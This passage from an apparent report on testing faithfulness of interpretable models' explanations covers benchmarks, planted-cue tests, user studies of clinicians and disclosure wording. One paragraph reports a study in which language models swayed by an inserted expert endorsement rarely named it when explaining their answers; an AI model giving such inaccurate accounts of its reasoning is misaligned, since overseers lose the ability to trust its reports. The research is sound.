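The conflict also appears outside constructed examples. *DeepFaith* (2025) compared explanation methods on ten faithfulness scores. In one of its comparisons, a simple map of pixel sensitivity had a much better infidelity score than Kernel SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values (0.004 against 0.038, where lower is better). Over all ten scores, though, Kernel SHAP had the better average rank (4.2 against 13.2). Someone who chose the score after seeing the results could therefore recommend either method.

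Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single score is correct in general, and that a team has to justify its three choices based on what the explanation is for.

The choice of score should depend on how the explanation will be used. A doctor who treats the displayed evidence as enough for the diagnosis needs the explanation to score well on sufficiency, and a good comprehensiveness score can't make up for a poor sufficiency score. For a credit notice, the choice also depends on the rules about what the notice must disclose.

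### Altered inputs that the model has never seen

All these scores have the validity problem because they depend on altered inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data. In a bank's data, for example, changing an applicant's age to 19 may create a record of a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment.

A deployer who buys a finished model can't train it on inputs with gaps, as Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did. But the deployer can replace a nodule with healthy tissue rather than a black square, and ask an expert who can't see the model's scores to reject unconvincing edits. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recommends marking a result as inconclusive if the edit is invalid, produces an impossible case or changes several meaningful things at once. A team should report how many edits it rejected, because if it discards half the cases, only the easy ones may be left.

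### FunnyBirds: built-in and post-hoc explanations on one scale

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, solved the problem by inventing the birds. They rendered 50 cartoon species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer can delete any of the five parts and redraw the scene. For half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, so a bird without a beak was nothing new to the models. (Such a bird could belong to several species, and the training counted all of them as right.)

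The benchmark translates every kind of explanation into an importance value for each part, then reports three main scores from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* combines several tests, including whether the prediction survives when only the important parts remain, whether it changes when they disappear, and whether the explanation avoids parts that don't matter.
- *Correctness* compares the parts' ranking in the explanation with their ranking by how much the model's score drops when each one is removed.
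- *Contrastivity* uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and tests whether the explanation for each species gives more weight to the parts it shares.

The table shows selected results. Random importance values would average 0.5 on correctness and contrastivity. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Chefer LRP are post-hoc methods that trace a prediction back through the network.

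| Model and explanation | Kind | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos network | Built-in | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ProtoPNet, boxes (corrected) | Built-in | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ProtoPNet, similarity maps (corrected) | Built-in | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| VGG16 with Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
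| Vision transformer with Chefer LRP | Post-hoc | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients | Post-hoc | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The ProtoPNet rows carry a correction because Hesse and colleagues originally reported a correctness of 0.24 and a contrastivity of 0.46, and concluded that ProtoPNet did poorly on both. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the benchmark's code. Fixing it raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity to 0.56. Replacing the boxes with ProtoPNet's similarity maps raised them further, to 0.83 and 0.64. (The completeness scores in both rows follow from their published component scores.)

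ProtoPNet's old correctness score of 0.24 should have looked suspicious because it corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52. The explanation would have had to rank the parts in nearly reverse order, which is much worse than guessing. Yet *SIC* (2025), which introduces another interpretable image classifier, still lists 0.24 for ProtoPNet and 0.72 for its own model. ProtoPNet's corrected score is slightly higher than the SIC model's.

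Built-in explanations have no general advantage in these results. They scored higher on correctness than the post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM on the older VGG16 network almost matched BagNet. The choice of encoder can matter as much as whether the explanation is built in. When Opłatek and colleagues switched the encoder in their own reimplementation of ProtoPNet from ResNet50 to VGG19, correctness fell from 0.73 to 0.48 and contrastivity rose from 0.50 to 0.80. A published score for "ProtoPNet" therefore doesn't apply to a hospital's version with another encoder.

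Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype, 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% covered four or five parts. This check is easy to repeat on any images with labelled parts. But it relies on the boxes, so it can't distinguish a bad match from a badly drawn box, and it needs to be used alongside the spatial misalignment measures.

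Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds are easier than medical images. A team has good reason to consider another model if one fails on FunnyBirds, but a model that does well still needs testing on the team's own data.

### Random explanations and new seeds

A faithfulness score means little without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score. Christiansen and colleagues tested graph networks using a measure of how much the class probabilities shift when the model receives only the subgraph shown as the explanation. On one of the two molecule datasets, ProtGNN got a perfect 0.00, but so did random subgraphs of the same size. The model's probabilities hardly moved whatever the subgraph was, so the perfect score gave no information about the explanation.

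The random evidence has to be comparable to the evidence in the explanation. If the explanation is a box on an X-ray, the random box should be the same size and inside the lungs, because almost any box would do better than one in the black margin. The comparison also has to alter the input and rerun the encoder, because in a concept model with a weighted sum, zeroing the three largest contributions always lowers the total more than zeroing three random ones, whatever the concepts mean.

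Reseeding tests whether another training run would have produced the same reasons. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) has a good procedure for comparing seeds. It trained 200 copies of a text classifier, kept those whose accuracy didn't differ significantly, and compared their explanations only on texts that all of them classified the same way. This way, differences in the explanations can't come from differences in the answers. A hospital's supplier could do the same with five copies.

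The results vary so much that a team can't assume either outcome:

- *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts vision transformers into three regimes by what their image patches reveal: aligned, inverted and unexplainable. In one setup, three seeds on the same data produced one of each.
- *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five equally good models for each of several online courses. The importance of the features varied considerably between models for some courses and hardly at all for two others.
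- *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026), on models of how immune cells recognise their targets, found similar explanations across three seeds.

The education and immune-cell studies used post-hoc explanations, so some of the variation could come from the explanation method. But built-in explanations can vary too. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) aims to find many nearly optimal ProtoPNets for a single task, which is possible only if the data allow more than one good set of prototypes.

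Prototypes and other learned features have to be matched before they can be compared across training runs, because number 17 in one run has no connection with number 17 in the next. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) paired features one to one across five training runs, all on the same fixed language model, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% of features matched. The paper also cites a rate of about 30% for much larger sets of features. If the developer also retrains the encoder, the directions in its latent space change, so it is safer to match prototypes by the photographs that activate them.

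As with additive models, explanations that differ between random seeds can each describe their own model exactly. A bank can therefore still report one as the reason for its model's decision, but it shouldn't present it as a finding about what makes borrowers default.

### Planting a false cue

All the checks so far test a model's explanation without knowing which features the model actually uses. Planting a cue in the training data creates a model that uses at least one known feature. For example, a developer could draw a small purple mark on most of the malignant lesions in a copy of the training data and train a new model on that copy. The mark predicts malignancy, so the model will probably learn to use it.

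The developer has to confirm that the model depends on the cue before judging any explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) measures this dependence with a "spurious score". The developer takes an input that lacks the cue and that the model assigns to another class, adds the cue, and records the probability the model now gives to the class associated with it. If adding a purple mark to an image of a benign lesion raises the predicted probability of malignancy from 5% to 90%, the model depends on the mark.

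The paper then compares each explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, and separately tests whether people who don't know about the cue notice the problem. The second test is closer to real use, because a doctor doesn't know in advance which shortcut to look for. As the paper's title says, post-hoc explanations may not be much help in detecting unknown shortcuts.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested four language models on multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The added sentence made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but when asked afterwards to explain their answers, three models attributed them to the expert's judgment in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. These were free-text explanations written after the answer, so the figures don't carry over to prototype or concept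 models, but the same test design can be used on them.

The likely result depends on the type of model. An additive model has a separate graph for every column, so a planted column that reveals the outcome will have a conspicuous graph. A prototype network may display a patch containing the purple mark. A concept model with 12 medical concepts has none for the purple mark, so the mark can affect the answer only by distorting the scores of those 12. The display might then show "irregular border, 0.9" next to a smooth lesion. A careful reader could notice that the score is wrong but wouldn't learn that the mark caused it. Tests for encoded answers serve a similar purpose for models that select their evidence.

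### Local data and expert predictions

A concept score that works on the developer's data may fail on the deployer's patients, scanners or customers. To test this, at least two local experts label the concepts on a sample of local cases without seeing the model's scores. The team then compares scores with labels for each scanner, site and patient group, because an average can hide a group for which the scores are useless. The team can also use the expert labels to calculate leakage measures. For a prototype model, experts look at each prototype's strongest matches among local images and say whether they see a common feature.

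Ordinary local cases aren't enough if two properties nearly always occur together. Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit in the model that responds to male doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from those texts could show which. The team needs cases that have one property without the other. For a "black wings" score, that means black-winged birds on pale sand and white-winged birds on dark rock.

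Schlinge and colleagues used this kind of separation when they compared prototype networks. They divided animal photographs by colour so that the test images had different backgrounds from the training images. A hospital could similarly hold back all images from one scanner for testing, or ask the developer to do so.

Having experts predict the model's output with and without the explanation is the most demanding check because it takes their time. It helps to add a third set of cases with explanations taken from other patients. If these improve the predictions as much as the real explanations do, the experts have learned something general about the model but nothing specific to each case.

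Users' good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, which would also have helped users predict its errors. Oh and Jin warn that even an explanation that passes every check describes only the model.

### How many cases are enough

If a team tests 300 independent cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The reasoning is short. If the true rate were 1%, each case would pass with probability 0.99, and all 300 would pass with probability

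0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so a failure rate of 1% or more would rarely produce a sample with no failures. For other sample sizes with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Thirty cases without a failure only show that the rate is probably below 10%, which is not enough assurance for a hospital that sees thousands of patients.

| Failures in 300 cases | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
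|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Independence is the condition that teams break most easily. Three hundred X-rays from 60 patients contain much less information than 300 from 300 patients, since a model that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the next. The cases also have to be a random sample of those the model will be used on. If the team picks clear examples, the 1% limit applies only to those. The limit holds for each group only if that group has enough cases, so 300 clean cases that include 30 patients with dark skin are weak evidence about patients with dark skin.

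### An invented validation plan

The clinic, model and results in this example are invented. A skin clinic wants to use a concept model that scores 12 concepts, such as "irregular border", and recommends an urgent or a routine appointment. The screen shows all 12 scores and their contributions, but no boxes. Dermatologists who disagree with a recommendation will use the screen to decide whether to examine the patient again. The clinic therefore needs to check use, meaning and completeness, but not place.

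The team writes down the cases and pass marks before it runs anything:

| Check | Cases | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the output | 300 patients, one photograph each | No mismatches | 0 mismatches |
| Change the evidence | 100 photographs, each edited twice: once to remove the leading concept's feature, once to alter the surrounding skin | Score at least halves after the first edit in 96, and moves by less than 0.1 after the second in 96 | 97 and 98 |
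| Random comparison | The same 100, with an equal-sized edit elsewhere on the lesion | Removing the named feature lowers the score more in 96 | 97 |
| Other seeds | Five copies within one point of accuracy, on photographs where all agree | Pairs of copies share two of their three leading concepts in 80% of cases | 84% |
| False cue | A copy trained with pen marks beside urgent lesions; dermatologists unaware of the cue review 20 marked and 20 unmarked cases | They flag at least 16 marked and at most 2 unmarked cases | 6 and 1 |
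| Local data | 400 patients, 100 in each of four skin-tone groups | ROC-AUC of at least 85% for every concept in every group | Lowest: 88% |
| Expert predictions | Eight dermatologists, 40 predictions each | At least 10 points more correct with the explanation than without | 14 points |

The pass mark is 96 out of 100 because the clinic wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, and 95 successes would just miss that. For expert predictions, the team has to analyse the results by dermatologist, because the 320 predictions come from eight people and aren't independent.

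The explanation fails the false-cue check. Dermatologists flagged only 6 of the 20 cases where a pen mark had influenced the model's answer, because the display has no entry for pen marks and the distorted scores looked believable. Averaging the results of all seven checks would have hidden this failure. The clinic had decided beforehand that the explanation must pass each check separately, so it can't use the explanation as planned.

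### After a failure, and when to test again

The team should first find out whether the fault lies in the model, the display or the test. FunnyBirds shows that the test can be wrong. Running the test code on a random explanation and on a simple model whose reasons are known takes little time and would catch many such errors.

If the display is at fault, the developer can often correct it without changing the model, by adding the missing scores, replacing an enlarged map or removing a box that misses its target. If a label is wrong, an accurate name such as "dark wings or dark background" is better than a neat one, although a deployer may reasonably decide not to use a model with such a concept.

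A fault in the model requires more work. The developer can collect better data, add a concept or retrain. For prototype networks, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* also offers a way to search nearly optimal models for one that doesn't use the offending prototype. The repaired model then needs new test cases. Passing the old ones proves very little, because the developer used them to find and fix the fault.

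Sometimes the deployer can keep the explanation for a narrower purpose. The skin clinic could take photographs before anyone draws on the skin and have its software reject images with marks. That would deal with pen marks but not other shortcuts, so the clinic would also have to stop treating a normal-looking explanation as evidence that the model uses no shortcut. A developer can use even an unreliable explanation as a source of guesses. For example, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* uses less certain methods to generate claims, then tests them by running the model on edited inputs.

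If no narrower purpose is safe, the team has to withdraw the explanation. The team may also have to withdraw the prediction if the hospital approved the model only because doctors could check its reasons. It must not lower the pass mark after seeing the result.

A pass applies to one version of the model, one display and one population. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

- After retraining, the team repeats all the checks that use the finished model, because a new training run can bring new reasons with it.
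- After a change to the display software, it reproduces the output again and repeats any check that uses boxes or maps.
- After a new scanner, camera, image format or patient group, it repeats the changes to the evidence and the test on local data.
- If people start using the explanation for another decision, the team goes back to the beginning and writes down which claims the new use needs.

Some changes happen without notice, such as a gradual shift in who applies for loans. Having the same experts label a small random sample every few months can show when concept scores begin to drift. Any serious mistake in which somebody followed the explanation should also prompt a new test, starting with that case.

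## How do people use these explanations, and how should they be told the limits?

An explanation can pass every technical check and still mislead the doctor who reads it, for example if she takes a good match as proof that the diagnosis is right. User studies suggest that such mistakes are common, and that people gain more from an interpretable model's predictions than from its explanations, which do little to help them notice a wrong prediction. Deployers therefore have to tell users what an explanation can't do, although there is much less evidence about which wording works.

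### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three kinds were built-in (ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet) and one was post-hoc (Grad-CAM). In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer. The researchers hid the names of the bird species so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

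| Explanation | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the correct species out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

(The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%.)

The first two percentages would be about equal if an explanation didn't help participants tell whether the model was right, and they are nearly equal for ProtoTree and Grad-CAM. ProtoPNet did better, with a gap of almost 20 points, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions.

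Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for signs that a given answer is right. But they can't show that the explanations caused it, because no group judged predictions without explanations. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Perhaps people assume that a program is usually right. A hospital would have the same practical problem either way.

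Asking users to choose among four explanations reduces this bias, since only one can be correct. ProtoPNet's users chose correctly about twice as often as they would have by guessing. But Grad-CAM's and BagNet's explanations hardly helped when the model's answer was wrong, which is when users needed help most. In those cases, Grad-CAM's users were right 26.4% of the time and BagNet's 32.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues give no such figures for the prototype models.

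*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how most prototype models reach their answers. It also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. The first objection is fair if the question is whether people can understand ProtoPNet's full explanation. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelmed participants in pilot studies, and a deployer would probably simplify them too.

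For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions on each path. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so they knew how to follow one. But they couldn't judge the patches as the model did, and the correlation between their similarity ratings and the model's was only 0.06. Kim and colleagues found no clear agreement for ProtoPNet either, but that result is weak evidence because the p-values they report imply only about ten data points.

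Participants still valued explanations, especially for high-risk uses, where believing a wrong one would do the most harm. To give them up, they wanted the alternative model to be 6.2% more accurate on average for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

### Visible workings and unnoticed mistakes

People also miss errors in models whose whole calculation is visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Every version gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences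 in behaviour had to come from the display.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a control group without a model. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But for ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was too high. Participants who saw that weight could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, had the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout.

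Participants with a model made smaller errors on ordinary apartments than the control group, but they would have made even smaller ones by copying the model's predictions. Among participants with a model, those who saw all eight weights did worst.

Professionals miss such problems too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists notice the jump that badly filled-in values leave in an additive model's graph. In census data about income, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predicted income spike there. They also added five other common problems to the task, then watched 11 data scientists explore the data, six with an additive model's graphs and five with SHAP, a post-hoc method.

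Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed 97 of them explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Users of the additive model read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users and were more sceptical of the model when its explanation was rearranged, which is a point in favour of built-in explanations. But only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy, although nearly half had seen a rearranged explanation.

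These results weaken the argument that readable models are safer because people can see and correct their faults.

### What the prediction does, and what the explanation adds

Some studies of clinicians look much more encouraging. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype model that sorts EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six categories. Eight medical professionals who weren't EEG specialists classified the same 100 recordings with and without the model, two weeks apart and in randomised order. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and every participant did better with it.

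That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped. The screen displayed a similar training recording next to a bar chart of the model's predictions, so a participant could have ignored the recording and chosen the answer with the tallest bar. The researchers had also selected recordings on which experts largely agreed, which were probably easier for the model than recordings from an ordinary ward.

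Barnett and colleagues say the explanations have "perfect fidelity" but acknowledge that only the model's final steps are interpretable. A clinician still has to guess how the model weighs properties such as wave height or the distance between peaks.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They modified ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. In each of three stages, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 images.

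| Who estimated the age | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and its explanation | 14.3 days |
| The model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate accounts for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement, and the remaining 1.4 days were not statistically significant. If Nicolson and colleagues had compared only the first and third stages, as the EEG study did, they could have reported that an interpretable model cut errors by 39%, and many readers would have credited the explanations for the improvement.

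Individual results varied widely around the average. When the explanations appeared, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the study is too small to show that explanations don't help. Clinicians also always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

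Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would find them helpful. One clinician wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", which fits the poor performance of ProtoPNet's boxes in technical tests. Another lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its predictions, and that clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days.

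### Why the studies disagree

Whether explanations seem to help depends partly on how often the model is right in the test. Suppose people working alone are right half the time, and an explanation raises the share of predictions they accept from 70% to 90%, whether or not those predictions are correct.

| Model is right in | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of test cases | 0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.5 = 78% | 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.5 = 86% |
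| 30% of test cases | 0.7×0.3 + 0.3×0.5 = 36% | 0.9×0.3 + 0.1×0.5 = 32% |

In both tests, the explanation makes people agree more, but one research team would report this as a benefit and the other as harm.

These results probably conflict largely because relying more on the model helps in some cases and harms in others. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study normally measure the fetal head and had no training in estimating age by eye, so the model was far better at the task and more reliance would have helped them. In the last stage, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. For HIVE's wrong predictions and the apartment with three bathrooms, more reliance could only do harm. A fair study therefore reports correct and wrong predictions separately, and compares the explanation with the prediction alone.

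Researchers also measure different things. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust in the model's decisions rose by 17.5% on average once they saw explanations. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant change in trust, although clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates. Neither result shows whether people relied on the model's correct predictions. In the melanoma study, trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the model and 4.8 when they disagreed, so trust partly reflected what they already thought.

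### Warnings, displayed uncertainty and training

The most promising warning in these studies was specific to the case and appeared while people were deciding. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants saw extra text pointing out that an apartment's layout was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A general notice that the model can make mistakes does not show people which case needs attention.

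Asking people for their own judgement first may also help. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. The evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate first or second, but a hospital can ask for a first opinion with little effort. Nicolson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which designs that push people to examine an explanation reduced over-reliance.

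Displaying the model's uncertainty did less than one might hope. In the melanoma study, the average trust score was 6.95 when the display reported high confidence and 6.96 when it reported low confidence. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argues that a model's ability to communicate its uncertainty is as vital as the prediction. That may be a good aim, but putting a confidence level on the screen evidently doesn't guarantee it. (Clinicians might still have checked the uncertain cases more carefully while reporting the same trust.)

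Evidence on training is indirect, because none of these studies compared trained with untrained users. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, yet few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists work with SHAP. The novices answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The novices let the explanations guide their analysis, while the experts started with hypotheses and consulted the explanations selectively.

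Reading a graph correctly and knowing when to doubt it seem to be separate skills. If a hospital trains its doctors only to read the display, they don't practise deciding when to doubt it. For that, they need examples of wrong predictions with convincing explanations.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments told one group how accurate the explanations had been in technical tests and withheld this from another. Such an experiment could randomly assign doctors to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its explanation, or both with a statement such as "In tests, doctors reading this display missed a planted shortcut in 14 of 20 cases." It would need enough wrong predictions to show whether the statement makes doctors reject more of them without rejecting more correct ones. Deployers should treat their own wording as untested until they have this kind of evidence for it.

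### What to tell the doctor, the patient and the auditor

The American standards agency, NIST (2021), proposes four principles that give a reference point for disclosures:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- *Meaningful*: individual users can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system generated the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

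Explanation accuracy, which is close in meaning to faithfulness, can conflict with the principle that explanations be meaningful. For example, a complete list of several hundred prototypes is accurate but unreadable. A short display can satisfy both principles only if it also indicates what it leaves out.

A system that follows the knowledge-limits principle doesn't just give a warning outside its limits, it declines to answer. That seems wise given the melanoma result, because if the software rejects photographs from an unsupported camera, safety doesn't depend on a busy doctor reading a note about cameras.

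Readers differ in what they can understand, so each audience needs its own text. In an invented example, a hospital uses a prototype model with 40 stored patches to rate photographs of moles. A dermatologist sees the rating and decides whether to take a biopsy.

| | Dermatologist | Patient | Manager or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explanation shows | The strongest match, its share of the points, and the totals for "malignant" and "benign" | "A program rated your photograph as suspicious. Your dermatologist then examined you and decided on a biopsy." | The 40 scores and their weights, which reproduce the prediction exactly |
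| What it doesn't show | Which visible feature the model matched, or whether the mole is malignant | "The rating does not mean that you have cancer." | What the encoder responds to, or whether explanations improve the dermatologists' decisions |
| How the hospital tested it | Blurring the outlined area at least halved the match score in 97 of 100 photographs | "We compared the program's ratings with the final diagnoses of earlier patients." | Every check with its pass mark and result, including the failures: reviewers missed a planted pen mark in 14 of 20 cases |
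| On which data | 300 patients at this hospital, only 22 of them with dark skin | "300 patients took part. Few had dark skin, so we know less about how well the program works for them." | How the hospital chose the patients, with numbers for each skin tone, camera and clinic |
| When to disregard it | Ink or a ruler in the picture, or a mole under a nail | "If your mole changes, come back, whatever the program's rating was." | After retraining or a change of camera, until the team has repeated the relevant checks |

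The dermatologist can tell in a few seconds whether each condition on her sheet applies. "Use with caution" wouldn't help her, because she wouldn't know which photographs to be cautious about. Her sheet should include the number of patients with dark skin because it directly affects which patients she should use the model for.

The patient's text leaves out the matched patch. A picture of a stranger's melanoma next to her own mole would suggest a diagnosis that nobody has made. She needs to know that a person decided, what the rating doesn't mean and what to do next. Someone whose loan a bank has refused needs more detail, because they may act on the reasons. The bank should say whether changing a listed condition would have changed the decision, which a decision tree's raw path doesn't show. (Legal duties to inform may require more than either text.)

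The auditor needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted a tool partly because it was public and popular, and a report that lists only successful tests encourages the same misplaced trust. The auditor should also ask how often staff accept wrong predictions with the explanation and without it. If the hospital has never measured this, it should say so in its report.

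### Rewriting a misleading caption

Suppose the dermatologist's screen shows a box on the patient's mole, a patch from a training photograph, and the caption "Classified as malignant because it looks like this."

The word "because" implies that one match is the whole reason, although 39 other scores contributed. "Looks like" suggests a visible resemblance, but the model measured closeness in latent space, where even car parts can stand in for parts of birds. "This" implies that the score came from inside the box, which is justified only if the display has passed a test of whether it marks the right location. The caption also omits the total for "benign", so the dermatologist can't tell a clear result from a close one.

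A single patch is also a poor guide to what a prototype represents, because it can't show whether the prototype mixes different features, such as a bird's head and its wing. In *Personalized Interpretability*, 54 participants looked at several patches for each PIP-Net prototype they were shown and judged whether it mixed features. They said yes for 91.7% of the bird prototypes, 86.1% of the car prototypes and 70.6% of the pet prototypes. These were the ten most suspect prototypes in each collection, so the figures don't show how common mixing is, but they do suggest that people can recognise it when they see enough examples.

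In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated ProtoPNet's prototypes for breast images and found the benign ones more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones. A caption that relies on resemblance to a malignant patch may therefore be using a less convincing prototype.

An accurate caption for the invented hospital would be:

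> The model scored this photograph 6.8 points for malignant and 5.9 for benign. The strongest match with a stored malignant patch contributed 2.1 of the 6.8 points. Blurring the outlined area usually lowers such a match score sharply, but the score does not show which feature the model matched.

If the hospital hasn't tested the box, it should remove both the box and the last sentence's claim about blurring. Even with a tested box, the caption is too long for someone who has a minute to decide, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results are a warning against crowding the screen. The hospital could keep the full text one click away and display a shorter version:

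> Malignant 6.8, benign 5.9: a close result. Strongest match: 2.1 points. Matched feature unknown.

Like the text about unusual apartments, the words "a close result" appear only on cases that need a second look. The hospital would have to choose the cut-off for "close" from its own test data. It should then test both captions with its dermatologists, include some wrong predictions, and keep the caption that helps them catch more errors.

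## Who is responsible when a built-in explanation misleads?

Before a misleading explanation harms anyone, a developer has usually designed the display and described what it shows, a deployer such as a hospital has given it to its staff, and a professional has acted on it. Each of the three has separate legal duties, and choosing an interpretable model doesn't by itself fulfill any of them. Few of the rules deal with built-in explanations specifically, so applying the law to them often means inferring from more general rules.

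### What each party can check

It is reasonable to divide responsibility according to who could have discovered the fault. Usually only the developer can examine the encoder, retrain the model or plant a false cue. The developer should therefore be responsible for what it claims the explanation shows, for the tests behind those claims and for instructions that state the explanation's limits.

The deployer knows its own patients, scanners and staff, so it should be responsible for whether the system suits them, for training and monitoring, and for telling people when a model helped make a decision about them.

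The professional is responsible for the judgement about an individual patient or applicant. A radiologist can see whether the area inside a box contains a nodule, but not whether the model's score came from that area. It would be unfair to blame her for not knowing where the score came from unless somebody had warned her that the boxes were unreliable.

### The AI Act's duties, and their new dates

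The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness and AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Four articles bear directly on explanations:

| Article | Who must act | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the output clear enough for deployers to interpret, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and any ability to explain outputs |
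| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that a person can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone, and the main elements of that decision |

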